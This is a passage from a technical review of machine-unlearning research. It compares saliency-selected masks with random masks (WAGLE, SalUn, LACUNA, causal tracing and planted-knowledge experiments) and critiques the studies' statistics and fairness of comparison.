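At the densities Jia and colleagues recommend, a selected mask and a random one are bound to be similar. If both have a density of 80% and are independent, then on average 64% of the model's weights are trainable under both masks, 4% are frozen under both, and the masks differ on the other 32%. At a density of 95%, they differ on only 9.5% of the weights, which leaves little room for a good score to improve on random selection.

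Freezing so few weights also restricts the update less than an ordinary change in learning rate does. Because AdamW's first steps are about equally large for every trainable weight, the length of the update grows with the square root of the number of weights it changes. A mask that leaves 80% of the weights trainable therefore shortens the update by about 11% (the square root of 0.8 is 0.89), as would lowering the learning rate of a full-parameter update by 11%. Jia and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each task and method between 0.000001 and 0.00005, and a search over that fiftyfold range could easily miss an 11% difference.

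Jia and colleagues found that WAGLE's 80% mask for TOFU selected relatively few weights in the attention layers' query and key matrices, and more in their value and output matrices and in the feed-forward layers. This suggests another control, which is to freeze the query and key matrices completely and train everything else in the layers. Those matrices make up about 17% of the weights in each layer of Llama 2 7B, so the control would have a density of about 83% without using any scores. If it worked as well as WAGLE, the useful information would be which kind of matrix to freeze. A random mask can test this only if it freezes the same share of each matrix as WAGLE does.

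Jia and colleagues found that the best density depends on the objective. They have no automatic way of choosing it and searched for it separately on each task. They plot only forgetting against density, so their plots don't show which density best protects utility.

It isn't clear why WAGLE needs to train so much of the model. Forgetting may require changes to most of the weights, or smaller masks may just need larger update steps. Lee and colleagues brought a Llama 3.1 model close to complete forgetting by training only 5% of its value vectors, about 1.2% of its weights. They used a learning rate of 0.0001, twice the highest rate that Jia and colleagues tried. The models differ, so this isn't a direct test, but it makes the second explanation more likely.

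### Random neurons against selected neurons

Lee and colleagues compared random selection with three other ways of selecting neurons. They used the blended models described earlier so that no method could benefit from stopping at a convenient point. They used NPO to remove 10% of the TOFU authors and allowed training to change 10% of the value vectors. AUES measures the whole trade-off between forgetting and utility, while MU95 measures forgetting after a 5% loss of utility. Higher is better for both, so an MU95 of −14 is better than −16.

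| Selection | AUES, Llama 3.1 8B | MU95, Llama 3.1 8B | AUES, OLMo2 7B | MU95, OLMo2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection did best in every column, but two of its leads are small. Its scores are averages over three random masks, and the standard deviations here are for those scores. On Llama, it leads WAGLE in AUES by 0.004, less than the standard deviation of 0.005. On OLMo2, it leads activations in MU95 by 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Its leads are clearer in AUES on OLMo2 (at least 0.040, with a standard deviation of 0.001) and in MU95 on Llama (at least 1.10, with a standard deviation of 0.33). Lee and colleagues give no spread for the selected masks, so we don't know how much those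 results would change if training were repeated.

None of the methods came close to removing the authors' influence at this level of damage. Before unlearning, MU95 was −20.37 for Llama and −21.10 for OLMo2, and a model would need about −1.3 to pass the usual test. Random selection improved the score most but was still more than twelve orders of magnitude short of that threshold.

Lee and colleagues had to adapt two of the methods to make this comparison, and the change to WAGLE may be serious. The original ranks individual weights by absolute score, while the adapted formula averages the signed scores of the 4,096 weights in a value vector. Two weights with scores of 5 and −5 would both rank high in the original, but they cancel out in the average.

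The sign may also favour the wrong neurons. WAGLE subtracts the term with the retain gradient. If that term dominates, a value vector gets a high average score when its forget and retain gradients point in opposite directions, which means a step that lowers the forget loss raises the retain loss. Selecting the highest-scoring neurons would then pick those where unlearning does the most harm. This depends on whether the code follows the printed formula, which loss produced the forget gradient, and the value of γ, which Lee and colleagues estimated from the curvature of the retain loss.

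A milder concern is that their version of MemFlex is probably closer to selecting value vectors by gradient size than to MemFlex's original idea of avoiding modules shared by the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to retain. It requires the cosine between a vector's forget and retain gradients to be below 0.95, which excludes only vectors whose two gradients are within about 18 degrees of each other. Any other vector qualifies if its forget gradient is large enough.

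Lee and colleagues also ran WAGLE as its designers intended, with scores for individual weights and a density of 80%. In two other follow-ups, they kept the neuron version but changed the density in one and the objective in the other. All three follow-ups used Llama 3.1.

| Setting | AUES, random | AUES, WAGLE | MU95, random | MU95, WAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of value vectors, NPO | 0.521 | 0.526 | −14.34 | −16.82 |
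| 10% of value vectors, RMU | 0.493 | 0.498 | −18.95 | −19.15 |
| 80% of single weights, NPO | 0.536 | 0.532 | −11.40 | −13.54 |

The last row, where both runs used the same learning rate, is the fairest test of WAGLE against a random mask, and it contradicts the TOFU results of Jia and colleagues. The two masks are almost equal on AUES, but the random mask scores 2.14 higher on MU95, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 across random masks. In the other two rows, WAGLE has a slightly higher AUES, by 0.005 each time, and a lower MU95, although the difference under RMU is smaller than the spread across random masks.

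The teams may disagree partly because they measured at different levels of utility loss. MU95 applies to a model that has lost 5% of its utility. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, the NPO model had lost 32% of its utility with WAGLE's mask and 53% with a random one, on their own measure. WAGLE's mask might be worse than a random one when the damage is mild and better when it is severe. But AUES also includes the heavily damaged models, and the two masks had nearly the same AUES. The models might matter too, since one team used Llama 2 and the other Llama 3.1. I trust the matched comparison more, because it doesn't depend on a single stopping point or on the redefined forget quality.

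Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each mask so that the model came close to complete forgetting. With 10% of the value vectors, random selection needed a rate of 0.00006, while activations and WAGLE needed only 0.00001. This suggests that the neurons selected by the scores have more influence on the forget loss, as one would expect from scores built to measure it. But with 5% of the value vectors, the scored and random masks used the same rate, so the greater influence isn't certain. Even if it is real, it wouldn't show that changing those neurons does less damage elsewhere.

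The main table has no row for a full-parameter update, so it can't show whether masking itself helps. The random masks offer some indirect evidence. When the random mask went from covering 10% of the value vectors (2.3% of the model) to 80% of individual weights, its AUES rose from 0.529 to 0.536 and its MU95 from −14.87 to −11.40. If changing fewer weights protected retained knowledge, the smaller mask should have done better. The comparison is rough because the unit changed along with the density, but it doesn't support the idea that a smaller mask is more selective.

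These results could still mean that the scores are poor and that better scores would beat chance. So Lee and colleagues then tested masks over neurons into which they had written the knowledge themselves.

### The same question in image classifiers

Habbati and colleagues ran the best-controlled test of SalUn's mask, though with image classifiers. They made ResNet-18, a standard image network, forget one class of photographs at a time by training it on random wrong labels for that class. They compared SalUn's mask at 50% density, a random mask of the same density, and no mask, with the same starting model, learning rate, number of epochs and retain loss. They did this for ten classes in each of two datasets, with three random seeds per class.

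All three versions completely stopped predicting the forgotten class. To see whether the network still recognised it internally, Habbati and colleagues averaged the network's features for five images of the class and checked how often other images of the class were closest to this average. They call this prototype recovery, and lower values mean more thorough forgetting.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
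|---|---|---|
| SalUn mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Fisher mask | 93.4% | 25.6% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the mask made no practical difference, and every version left the class far easier to recover than retraining did. Habbati and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether the data could rule out a difference of more than five percentage points, and all the CIFAR-10 comparisons passed. Passing this test is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, which may only mean that there was too little data.

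Prototype recovery is not very informative on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred narrower classes, because even a retrained network does no better than the unlearned ones. The results also varied so much between classes that the test comparing the saliency mask with the random mask and with no mask was inconclusive. Habbati and colleagues therefore rely on a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's features. Its results passed the equivalence test on both datasets.

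However, a five-point margin is too generous for the probe. On CIFAR-100, the probe recovered the class 92.5% of the time after SalUn and 87.4% after retraining, so even perfect unlearning would fall only just outside the margin. The differences between the masks, at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100, are more convincing than the test.

Changing the density didn't reveal an advantage either. Habbati and colleagues tried 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% on three classes, and the saliency mask was sometimes slightly better than the random one and sometimes slightly worse.

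### Why the masks were equivalent, and why language models may differ

Habbati and colleagues explain the result by where the gradient is concentrated. A ResNet-18 has four groups of layers followed by a classifier. On CIFAR-10, before any mask was applied, about 92% of the squared forget gradient was in the last two groups and the classifier. They argue that every mask therefore acts on the same part of the network. The Fisher mask supports this, since it selected nearly the same weights as SalUn and had the same outcome.

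But those late layers also hold about 94% of the network's weights, by a count of the weights in each layer, so a random mask puts about 94% of its selected weights there. A share of 92% is roughly what an evenly spread gradient would give, and on CIFAR-100 the share was only 81%. The masks do act on the same layers, but more because of how ResNet-18 distributes its weights than because the gradient is unusually concentrated.

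In a further experiment, Habbati and colleagues froze the last group and the classifier and trained only the earlier layers, which contain 24.8% of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, and the linear probe still found the class about as easily as before. On CIFAR-100, though, prototype recovery was 59.0%, compared with 25.5% for SalUn's usual mask. So the choice of layers can affect what remains in the network, even when the choice of weights within those layers doesn't seem to.

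This is one reason the result may not carry over to language models. The layers of a Llama model are all the same size, so a random mask spreads evenly over them, while a gradient-based mask can favour some layers. WAGLE's 80% mask selected most heavily from the early and middle layers. Gradient-based and random masks could therefore act on different parts of a language model, which they couldn't do in ResNet-18.

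The task is also different. An image class contains thousands of similar examples and has its own classifier output, whereas a forget set of invented authors contains many unrelated facts, which the model expresses in the same vocabulary it uses for everything else. Most importantly for selectivity, the experiment measured how thoroughly the network had forgotten a class, not how much other knowledge survived. Habbati and colleagues say their conclusions don't cover language models.

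They also claim that SalUn's masks are hardly specific to the class being forgotten, but this seems inconsistent with the measured overlap between masks. Masks for two different classes shared about 57% of their weights, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance, while masks computed from the same images with true and random labels shared more than 80%. The forget images therefore strongly influence which weights SalUn selects. The experiment does show that very different masks can lead to the same result, which is a bigger problem for saliency scoring than a lack of specificity would be.

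### Can a mask replace retain data?

Masks may be more useful when there is no retain set. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) added SalUn's mask to AMUN, a method for image classifiers. AMUN finds a slightly altered copy of each forget image that the model misclassifies, then trains the model on these copies with the wrong labels it gave them. This makes the model less confident about the original images with little effect on its predictions for other images.

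Adding the mask improved the results when the retain images were unavailable, but made little difference when they were available. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny suggests that the mask probably acts as a regulariser, stopping the model from drifting too far, and that retain images already do this when they are available. If so, a random mask might also help, because any frozen weight limits drift. Tuning also searched over mask ratios from 0.1 to 0.9, a setting that AMUN alone doesn't have.

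This pattern doesn't hold for every objective. In Fan and colleagues' experiments with random wrong labels, SalUn's mask helped a lot even though training included retain images. AMUN does little damage to begin with, while random wrong labels do more, so how much damage there is to prevent may matter as much as whether training includes retain data.

In ordinary use, SalUn's mask doesn't remove the need for retain data. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (Choi, An and colleagues, 2026) lists SalUn as requiring both real forget images and real retain images. The paper's own method, for image generators that produce a picture in a single step, needs only generated images and an average feature vector for the forget class. WAGLE depends on retain data even more than SalUn, since it uses them to compute the mask as well as to train. To test whether a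 mask can remove this need in a language model, one could set λ to zero and compare a saliency mask, a random mask and a full-parameter update on TOFU.

### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

A fair comparison needs the same starting model, forget loss, retain data and λ for every method, and must be made at equal levels of forgetting. Using the same learning rate and number of steps does not ensure this, because the model will forget faster with a mask that selects influential weights and more slowly with one that freezes most of the model. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by tuning each method separately and then comparing whole curves.

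Each method should also get the same number of tuning runs. A masked method has an extra setting, its density. If a researcher tries five learning rates for the full-parameter update, and the same five at each of five densities for the mask, the mask gets 25 runs and the full update gets five. Even if all the settings were equally good and the scores differed only by chance, the best of 25 runs would beat the best of five by 0.8 standard deviations on average. Choosing the settings on one forget set and reporting results on another would remove this advantage.

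The random mask should use the same unit as the selected mask and select the same share of each layer and each type of matrix, in addition to having the same overall density. Comparing it with a second random mask that matches only the overall density would then show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right layers. Both the random and the selected masks need several training runs, because even an identical selected mask can give different results when the order of the training data changes.

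The most valuable missing experiment is probably to test WAGLE on WMDP with gradient difference against a random mask that has the same density in each matrix. WAGLE's advantage in that setting is the best evidence that a masked update can beat a full-parameter update, and the comparison would show whether the advantage comes from the scores. Jia and colleagues trained for at most 500 steps on that task, at about five minutes per 100 steps, so each run would take less than half an hour on the two graphics cards they used.

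## Are the selected weights the ones that store the knowledge?

In Lee and colleagues' matched comparison, random masks did about as well as scored ones or better. One possible explanation is that the scores miss the weights that store the knowledge. Checking this requires a definition of "store", because a weight can be connected with a fact in three ways. Training may have changed the weight when the model learned the fact, the model's output may depend on the weight now, or changing the weight may remove the fact. Even in a model with two weights, a weight can meet one of these conditions without meeting all three.

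### A fact in two weights

The model y = a·b·x, with a = 8 and b = 0.1, returns 0.8 for the input x = 1. Suppose learning a new fact means returning 1.0 instead, and training does this by raising a to 10 while b stays the same.

| Weight | Before training | After training | Derivative of y after training | Weight × derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 |

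Any loss computed from y multiplies both derivatives by the same factor, so the gradient for b is 100 times the gradient for a. Saliency therefore selects b, although training stored nothing there. Unlearning with that mask would still work, because lowering b to 0.08 restores the old output, 10 × 0.08 = 0.8. Weight-times-gradient scoring ranks the two weights equally, since deleting either would make the output zero.

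The weight pairs (8, 0.1) and (10, 0.08) give the same output for every x, so no test of the model's answers could show whether unlearning had changed the first weight or the second.

The difference can matter when other knowledge depends on the same weights. Suppose the model has another output, z = 5·b·x, which is 0.5 for x = 1. Lowering b to 0.08 reduces z to 0.4, while returning a to 8 does not change it. In general, undoing exactly the changes that training made restores the earlier model, including its other abilities. This is the best argument for finding the weights that training changed, but it is weaker if the model has since learned other things through those weights.

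AdamW changes nearly every weight in an ordinary language model at every training step. Some weights contribute more than others to learning a fact, but checking which weights changed does little to identify them. Experimenters who want a clear answer have to restrict which weights training can change.

### Where WAGLE's selected weights lie

WAGLE's 80% mask for TOFU favours feed-forward, value and output weights over query and key weights, and selects most heavily from the early and middle layers. Jia and colleagues found that a mask of the largest weights has a very different pattern.

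They connect this with earlier research suggesting that feed-forward layers store factual knowledge, but note that some important weights are in other layers. They also see the preference for early and middle layers as consistent with *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a study of where a model stores facts and where those facts can be edited.

The agreement is weak evidence that WAGLE finds stored facts. At 80% density, even a fully selected matrix exceeds the average by only a quarter, so the mask can't favor any part of the model very strongly. And because WAGLE's score on TOFU depends equally on the forget and retain gradients, the pattern reflects the authors to be kept as much as those to be forgotten.

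Another explanation for the pattern has nothing to do with memory. Query and key matrices affect the output only by setting how much attention each token gets. A softmax turns their scores into shares that add up to 1. With two tokens, the derivative of a share p with respect to its score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when attention is evenly split but only about 0.01 when one token gets 99% of it. The gradients for the query and key matrices are therefore small where attention is concentrated, whatever the text is about.

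A simple control would compute the mask from questions about invented authors whom the model has never seen. If the same matrices and layers ranked highest, the pattern would reflect the architecture and the style of the questions, not where the model stores what it has memorised. Jia and colleagues compare WAGLE's pattern only with that of the largest weights.

### Checking one attribution method against another

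Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) argue in *LACUNA* that it is circular to use one attribution method to confirm another. Treating one method's answer as the true location of the knowledge measures only how well the other agrees with it. If WAGLE and integrated gradients selected the same neurons, they could both be wrong about where the facts are stored.

Two scores are particularly likely to be wrong together when they are computed from the same quantities. In the two-weight model, saliency and the Fisher score both select b, but their agreement is no extra evidence that b stores the knowledge, because both use the same derivative. The same goes for the large overlap between their masks in Habbati and colleagues' image classifiers.

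Many researchers use editing as a check instead. They change the neurons or layers that a method selects, and if the model's behaviour changes as intended, they conclude that the method found where the fact is stored. Hase and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the same edit would have failed elsewhere. Researchers also have to edit other places and see whether the edit works better in the ones the method selected.

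### Causal tracing and editing

Hase and colleagues made that comparison with causal tracing, a method for finding which layers carry the information needed to recall a fact. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle". In their example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001.
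3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved vectors for one token over a few adjacent layers, and see how much of the probability returns.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back when the vectors at a layer are restored. If restoring them raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.4, the effect would be 0.399/0.922, or 0.43. They restored five feed-forward layers at a time and used the largest effect across the tokens.

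They then edited the facts with ROME, which changes one feed-forward layer's output matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The test used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it knew. They edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

The correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. It should be positive if facts are easiest to change where tracing finds them. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

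The last two figures are less informative than they look because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, where it did worse. Most of the variance was therefore probably between the last layer and the others, leaving little for tracing to explain. But the result held when Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five editing tasks, which left more variance for tracing to explain. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

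One of the five tasks was to erase a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer, which is close to unlearning by gradient ascent. Tracing added at most about 1.5 points on this task, even though knowing where a fact is stored should be especially useful for erasing it. Tracing helped most in an artificial task where the editor had to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the prompt, of the same kind that tracing uses.

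WAGLE's preference for early and middle layers may reflect where edits tend to work rather than where the knowledge is stored. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, those layers were good places to edit on average, whichever layers causal tracing pointed to. ROME and a related method successfully edit layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J, even though tracing placed many facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

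Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Each layer adds to a running total that later layers use, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. They conclude only that tracing and editing address different questions, not that tracing is wrong. A model's output can depend on one part of the model, and a change to another part can still remove the fact.

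The study can't settle the question for parameter masks because causal tracing finds vectors inside the model, not weights, and works on blocks of layers. A score for individual weights could be more or less useful than a score for layers. The experiments also cover only short factual statements, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### Planting a sentence in known neurons

Testing whether a method locates the weights that training changed requires knowing which weights those are. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) chose the weights in advance. They used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models trained on text from before then. For each sentence, they picked a small random share of the value vectors across all layers and trained only those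 until the loss was below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for each correct token.

Each sentence had its own copy of the model, with its own randomly chosen set of planted neurons. A localization method then selected a fixed percentage of the neurons in every layer, and its score was the share of the planted neurons it selected. Selecting 1% of the neurons at random would find 1% of the planted neurons on average.

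Their other test used text that models had memorised during ordinary training, where nobody knows which part of the model stores it. They switched off the neurons that a method identified and measured how much of the passage the model could still produce. They also checked whether the model could still produce other memorised passages, as it should.

Chang and colleagues compared five methods. One scores neurons by activation, one uses integrated gradients, and one switches off neurons to see which matter most. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from network pruning and train a mask over the neurons. Both tests ranked the five methods in the same order, and Hard Concrete did especially well. This is some evidence that the neurons that training changed are related to the neurons the output depends on. The two-weight example shows that they can differ, but it doesn't show how often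 they do in a real model.

With Hard Concrete, switching off 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B (about 2,600) made the model get 57.7% of a passage's tokens wrong, on average. The model saw the correct earlier tokens at each position, so one mistake didn't lead to others. 2,600 neurons is a lot for a single passage, and the model still got over 40% of the tokens right.

The neurons weren't specific to the passage either. All five methods had trouble erasing one memorised passage without damaging others. As with NeuMuter, some overlap is unavoidable, because a model can be divided into only 200 non-overlapping sets of neurons of this size. Neurons selected this way may well store the knowledge to be forgotten, but they will store other knowledge too.

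The planted sentences may also be easier to find than ordinary memories. Chang and colleagues trained a few value vectors hard on one sentence, with no other text to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour, so those vectors might stand out from naturally trained ones.

### How LACUNA plants personal data

Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA to test unlearning methods on knowledge whose location in the weights is known. They wrote the personal details of invented people into chosen weights of two language models, OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-3 7B, while continuing to train the models on ordinary text, which makes the planting closer to real training.

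The experiment used 1,200 profiles from a larger synthetic collection, divided into six groups. Each group got a mask covering a random 5% of the individual weights, and the masks did not overlap. They excluded the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer blocks. Percentages of weights below refer to the part of the model that the masks could cover. The training text contained 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, 1.4 billion tokens of text about the profiles, such as articles and posts, and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about them.

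For text about a profile, the training code set the gradient to zero outside the mask for that profile's group. Ordinary text had no mask and could change every weight. The code combined the masked and unmasked gradients before each optimizer step, so the profiles' gradients never affected weights outside their masks, even through the optimizer's running averages.

The models also had to learn to answer questions in a fixed format. Boglioni and colleagues taught them this with separate profiles, training only the last two blocks to keep the planted weights unchanged.

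The forget set comes from three groups and the retain set from another three, so each set occupies a separate 15% of the weights. The benchmark covers email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. For each field, it uses 100 profiles to forget and 100 to retain, all of which the model could recall before unlearning.

The planting did little damage to general ability. The largest change Boglioni and colleagues single out is a 4% difference for the 7B model on a set of easy science questions, and the difference went the other way on the harder version of the test. But the models memorised fewer profiles with the mask than when training could change every weight, and with masks of 1% or 2% they didn't learn enough to be usable.

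The masks also seem hard to find by inspecting the finished model. A classifier trained to detect them from the weights got an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing.

### Measuring localization precision

LACUNA measures localization precision with the AUC, or area under the ROC curve. After unlearning, it scores each weight based on how much the weight changed. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the forget mask scores higher than a randomly chosen weight outside it.

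Suppose two weights inside the mask score 0.9 and 0.4, and three outside it score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The weight inside the mask scores higher in five of the six pairs that take one weight from each group, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A method that ignored the mask when changing weights would get 0.5 on average.

Boglioni and colleagues use several scores. Some measure only how much unlearning changed a weight. Others measure whether unlearning moved the weight back towards its value before planting, or compare the change with the one the same method makes to a reference model with nothing planted in those weights. They also combine all of these scores in a logistic regression. For each method, they report whichever score gives the highest AUC, so the published figures are best cases.

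The experiments tested three existing methods. SimNPO, which trains without a mask, is a version of NPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison and adjusts for the length of each answer. AlphaEdit changes the output matrices of a few feed-forward layers and restricts the changes so as to leave other knowledge intact. MemFlex selects modules by comparing their forget and retain gradients.

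| Model | Field | AlphaEdit | MemFlex | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | Email address | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.515 |
| OLMo-2 1B | Phone number | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.515 |
| OLMo-2 1B | Birth city | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.516 |
| OLMo-2 1B | Driver's licence | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.516 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Email address | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Phone number | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Birth city | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.513 |
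| OLMo-3 7B | Driver's licence | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.516 |

AlphaEdit and MemFlex are at chance everywhere. SimNPO does slightly better, and with this many weights the difference is too consistent to be luck. For the regression alone, Boglioni and colleagues sampled up to two million weights, which reduced chance variation to about 0.0006. But a planted weight still ranks higher in only about 51.5% of the comparisons. Part of that small excess may come from the planting, since some scores also depend on how much planting changed each weight. An oracle mask, which restricts training to the planted weights, scored about 0.91.

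Low precision didn't prevent forgetting. On email addresses in the 1B model, SimNPO reduced the share of correct tokens to 17.7% for the forget set and left it at 100% for the retain set. However, accuracy on easy science questions fell by 18 points, and the retention test was fairly lenient, because the retain questions were always about a different field from the forget questions. Even so, as in the two-weight example, SimNPO removed most of the answers while hardly favouring the weights that training had written them into.

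### What the low scores say about masks

LACUNA's design partly determined the results for AlphaEdit and MemFlex. It scatters its planted weights at random, so they make up about the same share of every large matrix, and no choice of modules or layers could locate them much better than chance. Selecting whole neurons would have the same problem, because each value vector of 4,096 weights would contain about 614 forget weights, give or take 23.

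Boglioni and colleagues partly address this by also measuring precision only within the components that each method can change. The scores didn't improve, so the updates weren't concentrated on the planted weights there either. But neither method tries to choose single weights within a component. Boglioni and colleagues also didn't run causal tracing for AlphaEdit, and instead edited layers 4 to 8 based on earlier findings that early and middle layers work well.

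LACUNA has not yet tested the single-weight masks that SalUn and WAGLE compute, which are the main subject of this question. There is reason to expect SalUn to score low. For one token, the gradient for entry k of neuron i's value vector is a_i δ_k, where a_i is the neuron's activation and δ_k is the gradient for entry k of the layer's output. This product does not depend on whether training wrote to that entry. A planted weight shares a_i with unplanted weights in the same value vector, and δ_k with unplanted weights in other neurons. Summing the gradients over many tokens doesn't change this.

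Saliency might do slightly worse than chance. Training directly reduced the profiles' average gradient at the planted weights but reduced it elsewhere only as a side effect, so the remaining gradient could be larger outside the mask.

The AUC also depends on a mask's density, because it is computed from the final weight changes and not from the selection. Suppose the forget weights are 15% of the total, a mask selects all of them along with some others, and training changes all the selected weights by similar amounts. The AUC would be 0.79 at 50% density, but 0.62 and 0.53 at WAGLE's recommended densities of 80% and 95%. So a WAGLE mask could include every forget weight and still score not much higher than SimNPO. It would be fairer to test selection by computing the AUC from the attribution scores before unlearning.

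Another reason a score near 0.5 is unsurprising for a full-parameter update is that an optimizer such as AdamW gives most weights steps of similar size. The changes would therefore spread across the model even if the planted weights had the largest gradients.

### Planted and natural storage

The larger uncertainty is whether random planting resembles how a model stores facts when training is unrestricted. In the two-weight model, training raised a from 8 to 10 only because b stayed fixed. At the starting point, the derivative was 8 for b and 0.1 for a, so plain gradient descent on both weights would have moved b about 80 times as far as a. Saliency would then have selected the weight that changed most during training.

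AdamW would have moved both weights by about 0.025, but nearly all of the rise in the output would still have come from b, because the output is much more sensitive to it. Ordinary training therefore tends to store a fact in weights with large gradients, which are also the weights that saliency selects. Planting facts in randomly chosen weights, as LACUNA does, removes this link. A saliency mask could therefore fail on LACUNA and still do reasonably well on knowledge that a model acquired normally, provided the same weights still have large gradients after training.

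Localization could also be harder in ordinary models. Boglioni and colleagues accept that such a model may not keep its memories in any small set of weights, which would leave no precise location for a mask to select. They suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data might confine it to chosen weights from the start, as LACUNA does.

Boglioni and colleagues also tried planting profiles in randomly chosen whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorised them about as well as with single weights. They used single weights for the benchmark because that makes no assumptions about a model's architecture. Planting profiles in whole neurons or heads would give methods that select neurons or modules a better chance. With whole neurons, for example, selective pruning could in principle find the right ones.

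To study natural storage directly, researchers could train a model on the same profiles without masks and record, at every step, how much the update to each weight lowered the loss on each profile. Adding up these amounts would give a graded measure of where the model learned each fact. Researchers could then compare any attribution score with this measure, without deciding in advance where the knowledge should go. Keeping separate totals for six groups in a 1-billion-parameter model would take about 24 gigabytes at 32 bits per value, which is manageable, though computing the groups' gradients separately would slow training.

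## Does unlearning improve when the storage site is known?

Even when the weights that store the forget set are known exactly, updating only those weights might not improve unlearning. Lee and colleagues wrote the forget data into known value vectors and found that unlearning there worked no better than unlearning in other vectors. Boglioni and colleagues seem to have found the opposite on LACUNA, where updating only the weights that held the planted data removed it well, did little damage and mostly prevented the data from being recovered. However, they did not compare this with updating the wrong weights, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether the forgetting lasted.

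### Unlearning in the right neurons and in the wrong ones

Lee and colleagues' experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model on the 90% of TOFU's authors that it should keep, training all the weights.
2. Choose 10% of the value vectors at random and train only those on the other authors, who make up the forget set.
3. Unlearn the forget set twice, starting from the same model. One run trains only the vectors from step 2, which is the oracle mask. The other trains a different random 10% that doesn't overlap with them.

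The model from step 1 serves as the retain model. The experiment was repeated with five random choices of vectors for each of two models and four objectives, and the table gives the averages. Higher is better for both AUES and MU95.

| Model | Objective | AUES, oracle | AUES, random | MU95, oracle | MU95, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | −10.00 | −10.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | −8.56 | −9.45 |
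| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | −13.60 | −13.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | −13.64 | −13.75 |
| OLMo2 7B | WGA | 0.605 | 0.609 | −13.77 | −13.88 |
| OLMo2 7B | NPO | 0.639 | 0.638 | −14.33 | −14.19 |
| OLMo2 7B | DPO | 0.568 | 0.561 | −13.52 | −13.62 |
| OLMo2 7B | RMU | 0.439 | 0.437 | −13.62 | −12.95 |

The oracle mask does better in nine of the sixteen comparisons, about what chance would give. Averaged over the eight rows, its AUES is less than 0.001 lower than the other mask's, and its MU95 is 0.05 higher. The choice of objective matters far more. On OLMo2, switching from RMU to NPO raises AUES by 0.2 with either mask.

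Lee and colleagues report that every p-value is above 0.3. This is weaker evidence of no difference between the masks than it sounds, because their tests shuffle points between the two trade-off curves and don't check whether one mask scores consistently higher across the five random choices. With NPO on Llama, the oracle mask leads in MU95 by 0.89 on average, and the average absolute difference is 0.90, so the oracle mask must have scored higher all five times, or lower once by a tiny margin. Their test gives this result a p-value of 0.31, but a paired t-test on the five differences would give roughly 0.04 to 0.05. However, the random mask scored higher almost every time with NPO on OLMo2, and sixteen comparisons should produce about one result this strong by chance. The lack of any overall pattern is therefore better evidence of no difference than the p-values are.

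The result also held when Lee and colleagues repeated the NPO experiment on another kind of data, synthetic personal records from LUME, which include phone numbers and email addresses much like LACUNA's. The oracle mask had an AUES of 0.482 and the random mask 0.473, a difference well within the spread across random choices.

### How other neurons can cancel a stored fact

Perhaps the oracle mask did no better because the objectives make poor use of it. They penalise only the model's final output, and many different changes to the weights can lower such a loss. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a more specific target, training the model to match the output of every feed-forward layer to that of the same layer in the model from step 1.

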